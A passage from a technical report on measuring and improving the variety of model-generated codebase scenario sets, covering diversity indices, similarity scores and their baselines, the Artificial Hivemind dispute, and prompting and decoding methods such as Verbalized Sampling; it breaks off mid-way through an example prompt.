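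Renaming can defeat this kind of search. The detector released with *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code* (2018) compares files by their identifiers and literals (values written directly into the code). If ClinicFlow had the same code as ParcelHub with `Shipment` changed to `Appointment` throughout, many of the tokens the detector compares would differ. The evaluator can run the search again with every identifier replaced by a placeholder. This second search will also match a lot of routine code that real programmers write similarly, so the evaluator has even more reason to compare its results with those from real projects.

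### Correcting for the size of the set

A small set shows less variety than its generator can produce. The 20 example projects have six themes, but three of these occur only once, which suggests that others haven't appeared yet. A standard estimate of the chance that the next project will have a new theme is the number of themes seen exactly once divided by the number of projects. Here that is 3/20, or 15%.

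Small sets also lower the effective number. If a generator chose evenly among ten themes, sets of 20 projects would have an average Simpson index of 0.145 instead of 0.10, giving an effective number of about 7 instead of 10. The most common theme would typically have about four projects, a top share of 20% instead of 10%.

For the Simpson index, the evaluator can remove the bias by counting only pairs of different projects. The example has 66 pairs of booking systems, three of inventory systems and one of delivery trackers, so 70 of the 190 pairs share a theme, or 37%. This raises the effective number from 2.5 to 2.7. A common correction for entropy adds the number of observed themes minus one, divided by twice the number of projects. Here it adds 0.125 to the entropy, which raises the effective number from 3.6 to about 4.0. It is only approximate and does little to account for themes that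 don't appear in the set.

The share of the most common theme is also uncertain. Even if booking had been chosen in advance as the theme to count, 12 out of 20 projects would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 39% to 78%.

To compare sets of different sizes, ecologists use *rarefaction*, which calculates how many species a smaller random sample from the larger set would contain on average. Suppose a second generator wrote ten projects with five themes, compared with the first generator's 20 projects with six. A random ten of the first generator's projects would always include a booking system, and would include an inventory system 89% of the time, a delivery tracker 76% of the time, and each of the other three themes half the time. Adding these chances gives an average of 4.2 themes, so at equal size the second generator looks slightly more varied. A difference of less than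 one theme could easily be chance, and the evaluator would need more projects from both generators to be confident.

### Building a reference distribution

Judging whether a set has enough variety requires comparing these measures with a reference distribution from real repositories of the same type and period.

*What Is Under the Hood?* shows how to collect one type of project. The researchers ran several GitHub searches for each function of construction software, such as project management or modelling buildings from photographs. They excluded forks, which are users' copies of other people's repositories, and retrieved the complete file tree of each repository. They treated two repositories as duplicates when their root-tree hashes matched. This hash changes if one character in any file changes, so an evaluator would need something like MinHash to remove near-copies as well.

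When an evaluator searches for repositories by function, the mix of searches, such as five for booking systems and two for compilers, largely determines how common each theme is in the sample. Such a sample can show which stacks real booking systems use, but not what share of real projects are booking systems. To estimate that share, the evaluator needs to draw a random sample and label it afterwards. Tamura and Tsugawa drew up to 2,000 repositories at random for each language and month, after excluding forks and repositories outside a range of sizes.

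The criteria for including a repository can change the result considerably. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) found traces of coding agents in 71.8% of projects created after late August 2025 that had at least 100 commits, 5,000 lines of code and ten GitHub stars. Tamura and Tsugawa, who set no minimum number of commits or stars, found commit messages mentioning a language model or coding assistant in only 4.0% of Python repositories created in September 2025.

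Much of this gap comes from the search methods, since Robbes and colleagues also looked for configuration files and pull requests. The minimum of 100 commits probably contributes too, because it would favour projects that agents helped to write. According to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026), a Japanese summary of GitHub's annual report, new repositories with configuration files for agents had on average eight times as many commits as those without.

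Public repositories may also differ from the private ones that scenario sets often imitate. Armature tried to correct its statistics for this, but outsiders have little data to check the correction.

With a suitable sample of real repositories, the evaluator can draw 20 at random, calculate the same figures as for the generated set, and repeat this a thousand times. If only a few of these draws have a top share of 60% or more, the generated set is unusually repetitive. This also removes most of the small-sample bias, because each draw is the same size as the generated set.

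The evaluator should compare the individual shares too, because an effective number ignores which values are common. A set split evenly between compilers and games has the same effective number as one split evenly between booking and inventory systems. A simple measure of the mismatch is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. If a generated set is 60% FastAPI, 20% Django and 20% Express, and the real shares are 20%, 30% and 50%, the differences are 40, 10 and 30 points. Half their sum is 40 points, so eight of 20 projects would need a different framework to match the real shares.

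### Real code is changing too

A reference distribution goes out of date, partly because models write more and more real code. Xu and colleagues studied 22,074 GitHub repositories linked to research papers from 2020 to 2025. They averaged naming patterns over the files in each repository and then over repositories, to keep large repositories from dominating. The share of Python function names in `snake_case` rose from 40.7% in early 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025. In the same study, models writing or rewriting solutions to programming problems also tended to use `snake_case` more than people did.

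That is consistent with models changing how real code looks, but doesn't establish that they are. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the trends began before language models were widely used, and research code may not be typical of other software.

To test whether repositories were becoming more alike, Tamura and Tsugawa used 27 measures of naming to calculate the average distance between pairs of repositories created in the same quarter. In Python, this distance fell by 19.7% between the first quarter of 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. It was also lower in the latest quarters for the other five languages, though the timing differed. A generated set could therefore have naming as uniform as recent real projects and still be more uniform than real projects from 2022. The cause is again uncertain, because the comparison can't separate the effect of language models from other changes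 in how people develop software.

Stacks and themes are changing too. GitHub's *What the fastest-growing tools reveal about how software is being built* reports that TypeScript became the most-used language on the site in August 2025, overtaking Python and JavaScript. According to @IT, TypeScript is the main language in 35% of repositories created in 2026 that show signs of agent use and 24% of those that don't. Robbes and colleagues found that the topics of new projects had moved heavily towards AI agents and coding tools, so a reference sample from 2026 could contain many themes that were rare two years earlier.

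The best date for the reference sample depends on its purpose. To check whether a set resembles the projects that agents work on now, the evaluator should use a recent sample that includes code written by models. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* (2026) reports that agents started over 40% of pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March, so even a sample from the start of the year may already be somewhat dated.

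If the evaluator instead wants to know how a generator's habits differ from those of human programmers, an older sample is better. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found no trace of Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI or Cursor's agent mode in a December 2024 snapshot of public code, but found 850,157 commits by Claude Code in one from October 2025. A cut-off at the end of 2024 would exclude most work by these agents, though not code that people had copied from a chatbot or accepted from an autocomplete tool. A sample from before June 2021, when GitHub released the first preview of its autocomplete tool, Copilot, would exclude most of that code too, but the popular frameworks and libraries were somewhat different then.

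The date has to apply to the code, not just the repository. Tamura and Tsugawa analysed the latest version of each repository, and about a third of those created before 2025 had their last commit in a later quarter than the one they were created in. A project from 2022 may therefore contain code that an agent added in 2026. The evaluator can avoid this by retrieving the last version from before the cut-off date.

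## Similarity scores and the baselines they need

Counting finds repetition only in the features that an evaluator thought to record. If every generated project handles errors in the same way, or opens its README with the same kind of sentence, a table of themes and stacks won't show it. Similarity scores need no feature list. The evaluator embeds each project and measures how close together the vectors lie. (Bloom's meta-judge doesn't need a list either, but a rating from 1 to 10 doesn't show which projects resemble each other.)

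Similarity scores are easy to calculate but hard to interpret. Two quite different projects might score 0.7 just because both are back-end services with a README in English, so an average of 0.8 may indicate less repetition than it seems to.

### Four scores for three projects

Most of the scores are computed from cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The *mean pairwise cosine* is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of different projects.

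*Rao's quadratic entropy*, or Q, is the average dissimilarity, where the dissimilarity of two projects is 1 minus their cosine. By convention the average includes each project paired with itself, which adds zeros. For n projects, the two scores are related by:

`mean cosine = 1 − n / (n − 1) × Q`

They therefore rank sets of the same size in the same order. If similarity were 1 between projects with the same theme and 0 between all others, Q would be 1 minus the Simpson index.

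Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, turn similarities into an effective number. The evaluator puts the similarity of every pair into a matrix K, with one row and one column per project, and divides it by n. The eigenvalues λ of the result show how much of the set lies along each of several independent directions. With cosine similarity they are never negative and add up to 1, so they can take the place of the shares in the entropy formula:

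`Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ × ln(λ))`

The score is 1 if all the projects are identical and n if no two have anything in common.

Suppose two of three projects are identical and the third has nothing in common with them. The rows of K are then (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the eigenvalues of K/3 are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Their entropy is 0.637, so the Vendi Score is exp(0.637), or 1.89. Two themes with shares of 2/3 and 1/3 would give the same effective number. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* extends the method to the other Hill numbers, and at order 2 these projects score 1.8.

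*Effective rank* applies the same formula to the embeddings' spread around their average. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) subtract the average embedding from each embedding before calculating effective rank. In the example, this leaves all three projects on a single line, so the effective rank is 1.

The next table compares this set with three projects that have different themes but a cosine of 0.7 between every pair.

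| Score | Two identical, one unrelated | Three themes, all pairs at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise cosine | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| Rao's quadratic entropy | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Vendi score | 1.89 | 1.89 |
| Effective rank | 1 | 2 |

The mean cosine and Rao's entropy make the set with the duplicate look more varied, and the Vendi score rates the two sets equally, because features shared across the three themes, such as the README format, count as similarity. For 100 projects on 100 different themes, with a similarity of 0.7 between every pair, the Vendi score would be only about 7. The score can be read as a number of themes only if projects with different themes have a similarity near zero.

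Effective rank avoids this problem because subtracting the average removes what all the projects share. But it ignores how close together the projects are. When Schaeffer and colleagues collected metaphors on twelve topics, those about time were the least varied within each model by Rao's entropy, but the second most varied by effective rank. Nearly all were close to the same metaphor, but their small differences from it pointed in many directions.

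### Limits of an average

Friedman and Dieng show that average similarity becomes less sensitive to new themes as a set grows more varied. If the average includes each item's similarity to itself, going from two equally common, unrelated themes to four lowers it from 0.50 to 0.25, while going from 20 to 40 lowers it only from 0.05 to 0.025. The Vendi score doubles in both cases.

The average also doesn't show whether features tend to occur together. For example, a set might contain two booking systems and two inventory systems, with two of the four projects built on FastAPI and two on Django. Suppose the similarity of two projects is 1 if they share both theme and framework, 0.5 if they share one, and 0 if they share neither. The mean pairwise similarity is then 0.33 if the set contains all four combinations of theme and framework, and also 0.33 if both booking systems use FastAPI and both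 inventory systems use Django. The Vendi score is 2.83 in the first case and 2 in the second.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 scores on sets whose correct order by diversity they knew. Each set had 10,000 items, and the sets in a series differed in the number of categories, how evenly the items filled them, or how far apart the categories were. On sentences from Wikipedia, the average correlation with the correct order was 0.88 for Graph Entropy, a score based on a network of the embeddings, and 0.77 for the Vendi score. Mean pairwise distance did much worse, and they advise against using it. The same advice applies to Rao's entropy with cosine, because it ranks sets in the same order as mean pairwise distance.

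These results may not carry over to codebases. Every item was a single sentence, and a scenario set has perhaps a hundredth as many items. Su and colleagues leave open whether their ranking of the scores holds for longer texts.

### Choosing what to embed

What counts as similar depends on both the text the evaluator embeds and the embedding model. Su and colleagues found that scores based on a model of writing style couldn't detect differences in meaning. Even among models designed to capture meaning, how well some of the scores worked depended on the model. None of the studies here compares ways of embedding a whole codebase, so what follows is an inference from what each kind of text contains.

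A README mostly describes what the project does and who uses it, so its embedding should reflect the project's theme. READMEs also contain product names and standard headings such as "Getting started". ParcelHub and ClinicFlow could have nearly identical code but fairly different READMEs, because one is about parcels and the other is about dental appointments.

The file tree mainly reflects the framework and layout. The trees of ParcelHub, ClinicFlow and StockPilot would look almost the same if a placeholder replaced the project names. A compiler and a game written in the same language might also have similar trees if both keep their code in `src` and their tests in `tests`.

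Embedding the code itself captures libraries, comments and programming habits. Most codebases are too long to embed at once, so the evaluator has to split them and average the embeddings of the pieces. Averaging tends to make projects look more alike because it reduces the influence of their unusual parts. Framework boilerplate also makes projects look more alike, so it is worth removing before embedding.

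A model can summarise every project in the same format, for instance by stating its purpose, users and main operations. The summaries leave out much of the boilerplate, but the model's stock phrases may make different projects look similar. The evaluator should use the same model and instructions for every project, including any real ones in the comparison.

It's best to report a separate score for each kind of text. High similarity between file trees and lower similarity between READMEs would suggest that the codebases repeat a stack or layout but vary in theme. A single score for the whole repository would obscure that difference.

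The evaluator can also test whether an embedding captures the intended feature, such as theme. A person labels some pairs of projects as having the same theme or different themes, and the evaluator calculates how often a random same-theme pair has a higher cosine than a random different-theme pair. An embedding with no information about themes would score 50%. When Schaeffer and colleagues did this for answers to 15 prompts, with a model labelling the ideas, the median score was about 73%, so the cosine of a single pair is weak evidence that two answers share an idea.

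### Counting only programs that work

Broken or incoherent outputs can raise all four scores because they are often unlike everything else in the set. *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024) addresses this by building each item's quality into the Vendi score. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures *effective semantic diversity*, which counts only differences among outputs that pass a check.

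Researchers adapted 108 competitive programming problems into open-ended tasks. Each task describes the input, such as a list of groups of four real numbers, and asks for a function without saying what it should calculate. A model wrote 32 functions for each task, and the researchers ran them all on the same test inputs. A function was valid if it returned a result for every input without an error. Two valid functions counted as the same if all their outputs matched, even if their variable names or internal structure differed.

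Shypula and colleagues used this measure to compare Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 base models with their preference-trained versions. The preference-trained versions scored about 2.3 standard deviations lower on the diversity of their code embeddings, but about 1.3 standard deviations higher on effective semantic diversity.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a base model writes 32 functions, of which eight work and all eight behave differently. A preference-trained model also writes 32, of which 28 work, but those 28 show only 14 different behaviours. Distinct working functions then make up 25% of the base model's attempts and 44% of the preference-trained model's. The base model's 24 broken functions add to its plain diversity but not to the effective measure.

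The preference-trained model still repeats itself more among the functions that work. Shypula and colleagues found the same when they compared only the valid functions from preference-trained models and from models that had received only supervised fine-tuning. This matters if an evaluator keeps generating until there are 100 working projects. Broken projects then take time and money but never enter the set, so the set's variety depends on how much the working projects repeat. The measure over all attempts is more relevant when the number of generator calls is fixed.

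Besides counting distinct valid functions, Shypula and colleagues define a pairwise score. The formula as printed is flawed because it treats a working function and a broken one as different. A set with 16 identical working functions and 16 broken ones would score 0.52, although it has only one behaviour, while the simple count would give it 1/32, or 0.03. If the published comparisons used the printed formula, some of the differences between models could come from the mix of working and broken functions.

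Whole codebases are harder to compare by behaviour, because a booking system and a compiler don't accept the same inputs. Even when two projects accept the same requests, a trivial difference in output would make them count as distinct. An evaluator could keep the general approach by requiring each project to build and pass its checks, then counting the distinct themes among those that do.

### The dispute over the Artificial Hivemind

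The best-known claim that language models give homogeneous answers rests on average cosine similarity. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, took 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot and had each of 25 models answer every request 50 times. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8.

Answers from different models were also similar, with average similarity scores from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. Jiang and colleagues report that randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Two Qwen models produced an identical motto for a social media page. The paper concludes that models repeat both themselves and each other.

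Schaeffer and colleagues object to this reference because it pairs answers to different requests. One pair matches an introduction to an invented religion with an account of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Any writer who stays on topic will produce answers to the same request that are more alike than those two.

They argue for comparing answers that express different ideas in response to the same prompt, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The *similarity baseline* is the similarity expected between such answers. They estimated it using answers from 43 of the models that Jiang and colleagues had tested. They identified different ideas both by clustering the answers' embeddings and by having Claude Fable 5 label the idea in each answer from the text alone.

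| Pairs of answers | Median cosine | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | About 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different clusters | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same prompt, different labelled ideas | 0.70 | 20% |

The clusters come from the same embeddings as the cosines, so the second row is partly circular. The labels don't have this problem and give nearly the same median. A cosine above 0.8 is therefore poor evidence that two answers share an idea.

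Some convergence remains. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, same-prompt pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceed a similarity of 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. This rough ratio uses a figure of 61.2% from answers that Jiang and colleagues sampled with a method meant to increase variety. Their text describes the figure as a share of pairs, but their chart seems to show averages for whole groups of answers, which would make the comparison uneven.

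The baseline could also be too high because it comes entirely from model answers. If all models write about a topic in a similar style, that style raises the baseline and hides some of the homogeneity. Finer labels also raise it, because they split one idea into several. With the labelled ideas, the baseline ranges from 0.33 to 0.81 across prompts, so an evaluator can't simply reuse 0.70 for a set of codebases.

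Neither paper has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so human answers might be concentrated too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online participants but discarded it because they suspected that models had written most of the submissions.

The current text of Jiang and colleagues' paper is more cautious than the passages that Schaeffer and colleagues quote. It says that the randomly paired answers are not a matched baseline for convergence on the same prompt.

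#### Repetition within and between models

Rao's entropy helps separate the two kinds of repetition that Jiang and colleagues describe. If every model contributes the same number of answers, the entropy of the whole collection equals the average entropy within models plus the spread between the models' average answers. In the metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 newer models, the total entropy was 0.341 and the average within models was 0.191. The remaining 0.150, or 44% of the total, came from differences between models. An evaluator who uses several generators could do the same calculation to see how much of a scenario set's variety comes from within generators and how much from differences between them.

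Jiang and colleagues also measured convergence between models by taking the 50 most similar answers out of 1,250 for each request and counting how many models they came from. The average was about eight. If all 50 came from a single model, that would mean the models were completely distinct. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22 models. Eight lies between these two values, and neither paper establishes what number a varied group of writers would produce.

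### One dominant answer and a long tail

The main illustration in *Artificial Hivemind* uses 1,250 answers to a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues reduced the answers' embeddings to two dimensions and saw two main clusters, one calling time a river and the other calling it a weaver.

A two-dimensional plot leaves out most of the differences between embeddings. In the metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected, two dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of the variance, depending on the topic and the embedding model. Their clustering methods nearly always found more than two groups, though very coarse settings produced two, and the number depended heavily on the method. An evaluator shouldn't estimate the number of themes in a set by counting clumps in such a plot.

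Schaeffer and colleagues then had Claude Fable 5 read 750 metaphors about time, 50 from each of 15 models, and record every image. A river appeared in 80.5% of answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. The rest of the 37 images each appeared less often.

Much of the tail came from answers that listed several metaphors instead of choosing one. Five of the models gave nearly all of these answers. Among the 617 answers with a single metaphor, the river's share was 85.1%, and the effective number of images was 1.86, compared with 6.23 for all answers. Similarly, when a generator proposes several projects in one request, the list may look varied even if the generator would nearly always choose the same project when asked for one.

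An average similarity can't distinguish a set with one dominant theme and many rare ones from a set split between two themes. Suppose the cosine is 0.9 between two projects with the same theme and 0.7 between any other two. A set with 70 booking systems and 30 projects on 30 other themes has an average of 0.80, and so does a set with 50 booking systems and 50 inventory systems. The sets differ in their top share (70% versus 50%) and number of themes (31 versus two).

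In the first set, the generator has already produced rare themes, so changing the prompt may be enough to get more of them. Rewording the metaphor prompt increased the measured variety in a test by Schaeffer and colleagues. But if a large set contains only two themes, the evaluator may have to supply others.

### Finding a baseline for codebases

Evaluators can measure two baselines that the metaphor studies show to be important. For the first, they generate projects with a different assigned theme for each, keeping the rest of the prompt, the generator and the embedding method the same. The average cosine similarity between these projects estimates how similar the generator's work is when no theme repeats.

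The other baseline comes from real projects written to similar briefs, which GitHub searches can supply. Independent submissions to the same assignment would match the brief more closely, although they may share starter code. A human baseline needs the same early cut-off date as a reference sample of human code, or the comparison may have the same problem as the discarded pilot.

The comparison is more informative if the evaluator separates pairs that share a theme from pairs that don't. The table shows invented results.

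| Projects | Cosine, same theme | Cosine, different themes | Pairs with the same theme | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 0.86 | 0.76 | 30% | 0.79 |
| Real | 0.74 | 0.66 | 10% | 0.67 |

The generated set's average similarity score is 0.12 higher than that of the real projects. If its themes repeated only as often as theirs, its average would still be 0.77, so repeated themes account for only 0.02 of the gap. The rest comes from how the generator writes projects, including its choice of stack, layout and phrasing, and assigning more varied themes would do little to reduce it.

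The threshold for near-duplicates should also come from the baseline. The evaluator could choose the cosine similarity that only 5% of generated pairs with different themes exceed, then look for pairs above it in the main set. Even if no themes repeated, about 5% of pairs would exceed the threshold, which is almost 250 of the 4,950 pairs in a set of 100 projects.

These pairs aren't independent, since each project belongs to 99 of them. Treating all 4,950 pairs as separate observations would greatly overstate the precision of the average. A better check is to leave out one project at a time and see how much the average changes.

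### Which score to use

| Question | Score |
|---|---|
| Are the projects closer together than expected? | Mean pairwise cosine, next to both baselines |
| How much of the variety comes from using several generators? | Rao's quadratic entropy, within and between generators |
| In how many independent ways do the projects differ? | Effective rank |
| How many completely different projects would be equally varied? | Vendi score, compared with a baseline set of the same size |
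| How many different working programs does a fixed number of calls produce? | Effective semantic diversity |
| Does one theme dominate the set? | Top share of labelled themes |

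## Prompting and decoding for different projects

An evaluator who finds too much repetition can first try changing the generator's settings or prompt. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from poems, stories, metaphors, short factual questions and maths problems. The few measurements on code concern the choice of libraries and tools, so the effect sizes here are only a rough guide to codebases.

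### Temperature, top-p and min-p

A model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program draws one token. Decoding settings change how the program draws without changing the prompt.

*Temperature* (T) raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, a lower one shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, and a higher one flattens the distribution. *Top-p* keeps the most likely tokens, in order, until their probabilities total at least p, and discards the rest. *Min-p* discards every token whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the most likely token's.

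Suppose a single token decides a project's theme, and the generator gives booking 90%, inventory 9% and a compiler 1%.

| Setting | Booking | Inventory | Compiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| T = 0.7 | 96% | 4% | 0.2% |
| T = 1.4 | 81% | 16% | 3% |
| T = 1, top-p = 0.95 | 91% | 9% | 0 |
| T = 1.4, then min-p = 0.05 | 84% | 16% | 0 |

Top-p and min-p only remove tokens, so at a fixed temperature neither should add variety. They are meant to make a higher temperature usable by removing the nonsense it would otherwise let through, but in the example they also remove the compiler.

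Even at a temperature of 1.4, four projects in five are booking systems, and raising the temperature further soon damages the code. Suppose a program has 5,000 tokens, and at a temperature of 1 each token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of breaking it. About 5% of programs would be broken. At 1.4, the chance per token rises to about 1 in 3,700, and about 74% of programs would be broken.

In a real project, the theme seldom depends on one token. The model samples thousands of tokens, nearly all of which determine wording or details of the code, and many different openings lead to the same theme. A README that starts with "A lightweight service" and one that starts with "This API" can both go on to describe dental appointments. Flattening the token distribution therefore changes a lot of wording for every theme it changes. In the metaphor study by Schaeffer and colleagues, all 15 models ran at a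 temperature of 1, and four-fifths of their answers about time still mentioned a river.

Zhang and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4 on poems by GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. At every temperature, they got a better balance of diversity and quality by prompting for several poems, each with a probability. They didn't test temperature on code.

If an evaluator raises the temperature, it makes sense to raise it only for generating the specification, where a strange word does little harm, and to generate the code at the usual setting.

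#### The dispute over min-p

*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen et al., 2025) introduced min-p as a way to get more creative text that stays coherent. Jiang and colleagues used min-p in *Artificial Hivemind* and found that 81% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.7. They concluded that developers would have to solve the repetition problem in training.

Schaeffer and colleagues reply that this result is uninformative if min-p doesn't increase diversity. They cite an earlier reanalysis, which some of them co-wrote, of the human ratings that Nguyen and colleagues released. According to that reanalysis, the original paper left out a third of the scores, and the full data show no advantage for min-p in quality, diversity or the balance between them. Nguyen and colleagues later added a second human study, which also showed no advantage when reanalysed.

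Zhang and colleagues report that raising min-p from 0 to 0.1 made poems by two open models more diverse and slightly worse. This is the opposite of the expected effect, since a higher threshold removes more tokens. They don't explain the result, so it is weak support for min-p. An evaluator loses little by ignoring min-p, which also requires access to the model's token probabilities.

### Asking for originality

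The next simplest change is to ask for something original. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this with five rewordings of "Write a metaphor about" a topic, using 12 topics and 15 models, with 50 answers for each combination. They chose all five before seeing any results:

- The first adds the word "creative".
- The second asks for an original, memorable metaphor without clichés.
- The third asks the model to draw on an unexpected domain.
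- The fourth casts the model as a poet known for startling images.
- The fifth tells it to think of the metaphor most models would write, then choose a different approach.

All five prompts raised the average effective rank, which measures how many directions the answers' embeddings spread in. The poet prompt raised it the most. For this prompt and the one about avoiding the usual answer, Claude Fable 5 also labelled the main idea in samples of 100 answers per topic.

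| Average over 12 topics | Plain prompt | Poet prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank within one model | 17.4 | 28.9 |
| Effective rank, all models together | 43.7 | 120.2 |
| Share of the most common idea, among answers the labeller could place | 48% | 34% |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.34 | 3.99 |

The change in the number of ideas was not statistically significant. The prompt about avoiding the usual answer gave almost the same number, 3.97. Length doesn't explain the rise in effective rank, because the poet prompt's answers were about a quarter shorter than the plain prompt's.

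The idea count could miss some variety. It included only ideas that at least ten of the 100 answers shared, and the share of answers that fitted none of them rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Some of those answers may have contained rare new ideas, while others may have been hard to interpret. With only 12 topics, the test could also easily miss a moderate increase in variety. The clearest improvement is that the most common idea was less far ahead of the others.

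Asking for originality could affect codebases the way it affects metaphors. The generator might rename ParcelHub to Tidewarden, have it deliver supplies to lighthouses and write a livelier README. The embedding would change a lot, but the project could still be a FastAPI service in which staff update the status of deliveries. This is an inference from metaphors, but rewording prompts also had little effect on Claude Code's choice of tools in Ong and Vikati's February study. They didn't ask for originality, which might have had more effect.

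An instruction about a specific feature seems more promising than a general request for originality. The SWE-Playground prompt excludes simple record-keeping applications, so a generator that follows it can't just rename the usual application, though it could still settle on another default among the remaining projects. Originality also makes projects less realistic, since few companies maintain highly unusual software. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't measure whether their rewordings affected quality.

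### Several ideas in one call

The evaluator can ask for several project ideas at once, rather than asking for one project a hundred times, so that the generator can avoid repeating itself within the list. The evaluator should ask for short specifications and have the generator build each one in a separate call, because several full codebases would make a very long response.

Zhang and colleagues compared sending separate requests, repeatedly asking for "another" answer in one conversation, and asking for a list of answers. They also tested their own method, Verbalized Sampling, in which the model is asked to list answers with a probability for each. They used models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

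| Method | Poems | Stories | Jokes | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate requests | 11 | 22 | 30 | 10% |
| "Another" in one conversation | 15 | 26 | 58 | 51% |
| List | 18 | 30 | 58 | 64% |
| List with probabilities | 22 | 35 | 62 | 67% |

The first three columns are embedding-based diversity scores (in percent), averaged over nine or ten models. For questions such as "Name a US state", the last column gives the share of all correct answers that appeared at least once in 100 responses. Lists had five items in the creative tasks and 20 in the factual ones.

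A plain list accounts for most of the improvement, from about 60% for stories to about 95% for factual questions. Human raters gave similar results for jokes. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), pairs of jokes scored 1.83 with separate requests, 2.93 with lists and 3.01 with lists that included probabilities.

#### Repetition between lists

Separate lists can still repeat each other. Suppose an evaluator makes 20 calls for five ideas each, and every list contains one booking system. Booking systems then make up 20% of the 100 ideas. That share might be far lower than if each idea were requested separately, but more calls of this kind won't reduce it. If all 20 lists were identical, the effective number of themes would be only five, even if the ideas within each list were all different.

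Longer lists lower this limit but cause other problems. When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of poems per call from one to 20, diversity generally rose and quality fell. A long list can also develop a pattern, because each item depends on the form of earlier items as well as their content. After "booking for dentists" and "booking for vets", the most likely next item may be "booking for opticians". Another list might repeatedly go through healthcare, education and finance in the same order. Fortier and colleagues found that conventional examples in a prompt increase repetition, which makes these patterns plausible, but none of the studies here measured them in lists of software projects.

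#### Keeping a record of used ideas

To avoid repetition between calls, the evaluator can keep a running list of used ideas and include it in every new request. The prompt might describe each earlier project in one line and ask for one with a different purpose. At 20 tokens a line, 100 ideas add about 2,000 tokens, far fewer than the codebases themselves would.

The closest test asks the model for "another" answer while all its earlier answers remain in the conversation. This did worse than asking for a list of poems, stories or answers to factual questions, sometimes by a lot. On factual questions, Claude 4 Sonnet covered 60% of the correct answers when asked for a list but only 20% when asked for another answer each time. The follow-up request didn't tell the model to avoid its earlier answers, so an explicit instruction to avoid them might work better.

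A generator told to avoid earlier ideas can follow the instruction too literally. If it is told that ClinicFlow exists, it may propose an appointment app for a garage. The evaluator can reduce this by recording the broader theme of each idea and telling the generator which themes already have enough projects. The record can also cover stacks and names, since a project with a new theme may still reuse a name like Maya. However, each request has to wait for the previous idea, so the evaluator can't generate all the ideas in parallel, but can still build the codebases in parallel afterwards.

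### Verbalized Sampling

Zhang and colleagues argue that the form of a request determines which typical answer a model gives. A request for one joke gets the most typical joke, while a request for a list gets a typical list, whose items the model treats as about equally likely. In Verbalized Sampling, the model is asked for several answers with a probability for each. Zhang and colleagues expect the typical response to this request to reflect the range of answers in the model's original training data, which would avoid the narrowing that preference training causes.

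The benefit of adding probabilities to a list varied a lot between models. GPT-4.1's poems scored 10.6 for diversity with either separate requests or a plain list, and 15.2 with probabilities. For OpenAI's o3, a plain list did slightly better than one with probabilities, at 26.8 against 26.0. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity over separate requests as smaller ones did. Quality sometimes fell as diversity rose, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's quality score for GPT-4.1's poems dropped from 68.6 to 63.7.

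Having the model reason before it writes the list, or asking for further batches in the same conversation, often worked even better. Asking for further batches is easy to combine with a record of used ideas.

#### Results on synthetic data

The experiment most similar to scenario writing used maths questions. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each write 1,000 competition questions, in batches of five where the method allowed it, and had another model write the solutions. They then trained three small models on each set and tested them on three maths benchmarks.

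| Training questions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 32.8% |
| Separate requests | 30.6% |
| Lists | 34.3% |
| Lists with probabilities | 36.1% |
| Several batches with probabilities | 37.5% |

Questions from separate requests made the trained models worse on average. More varied questions probably helped the other methods do better, but accuracy measures variety only indirectly, and the published averages have no error bars.

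In a second experiment, GPT-4.1's task was to write plausible but wrong solutions to school maths problems, which is rather like planting a bug in a codebase. With separate requests, only 34% of the solutions were wrong, and most of these contained the same wrong answer. Verbalized Sampling with reasoning raised the share of wrong solutions to 89% and produced a wider range of mistakes. Zhang and colleagues also give a prompt for inventing programming challenges, but their synthetic-data results cover only maths.

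#### A request for ten project ideas

For the back-end projects in this report's running example, the request might read:

```
Propose 10 back-end projects that a company could maintain.
For each, give its purpose in one line, its language and
framework, and a probability from 0 to 1. The probability is
your estimate of how often you would propose this project if
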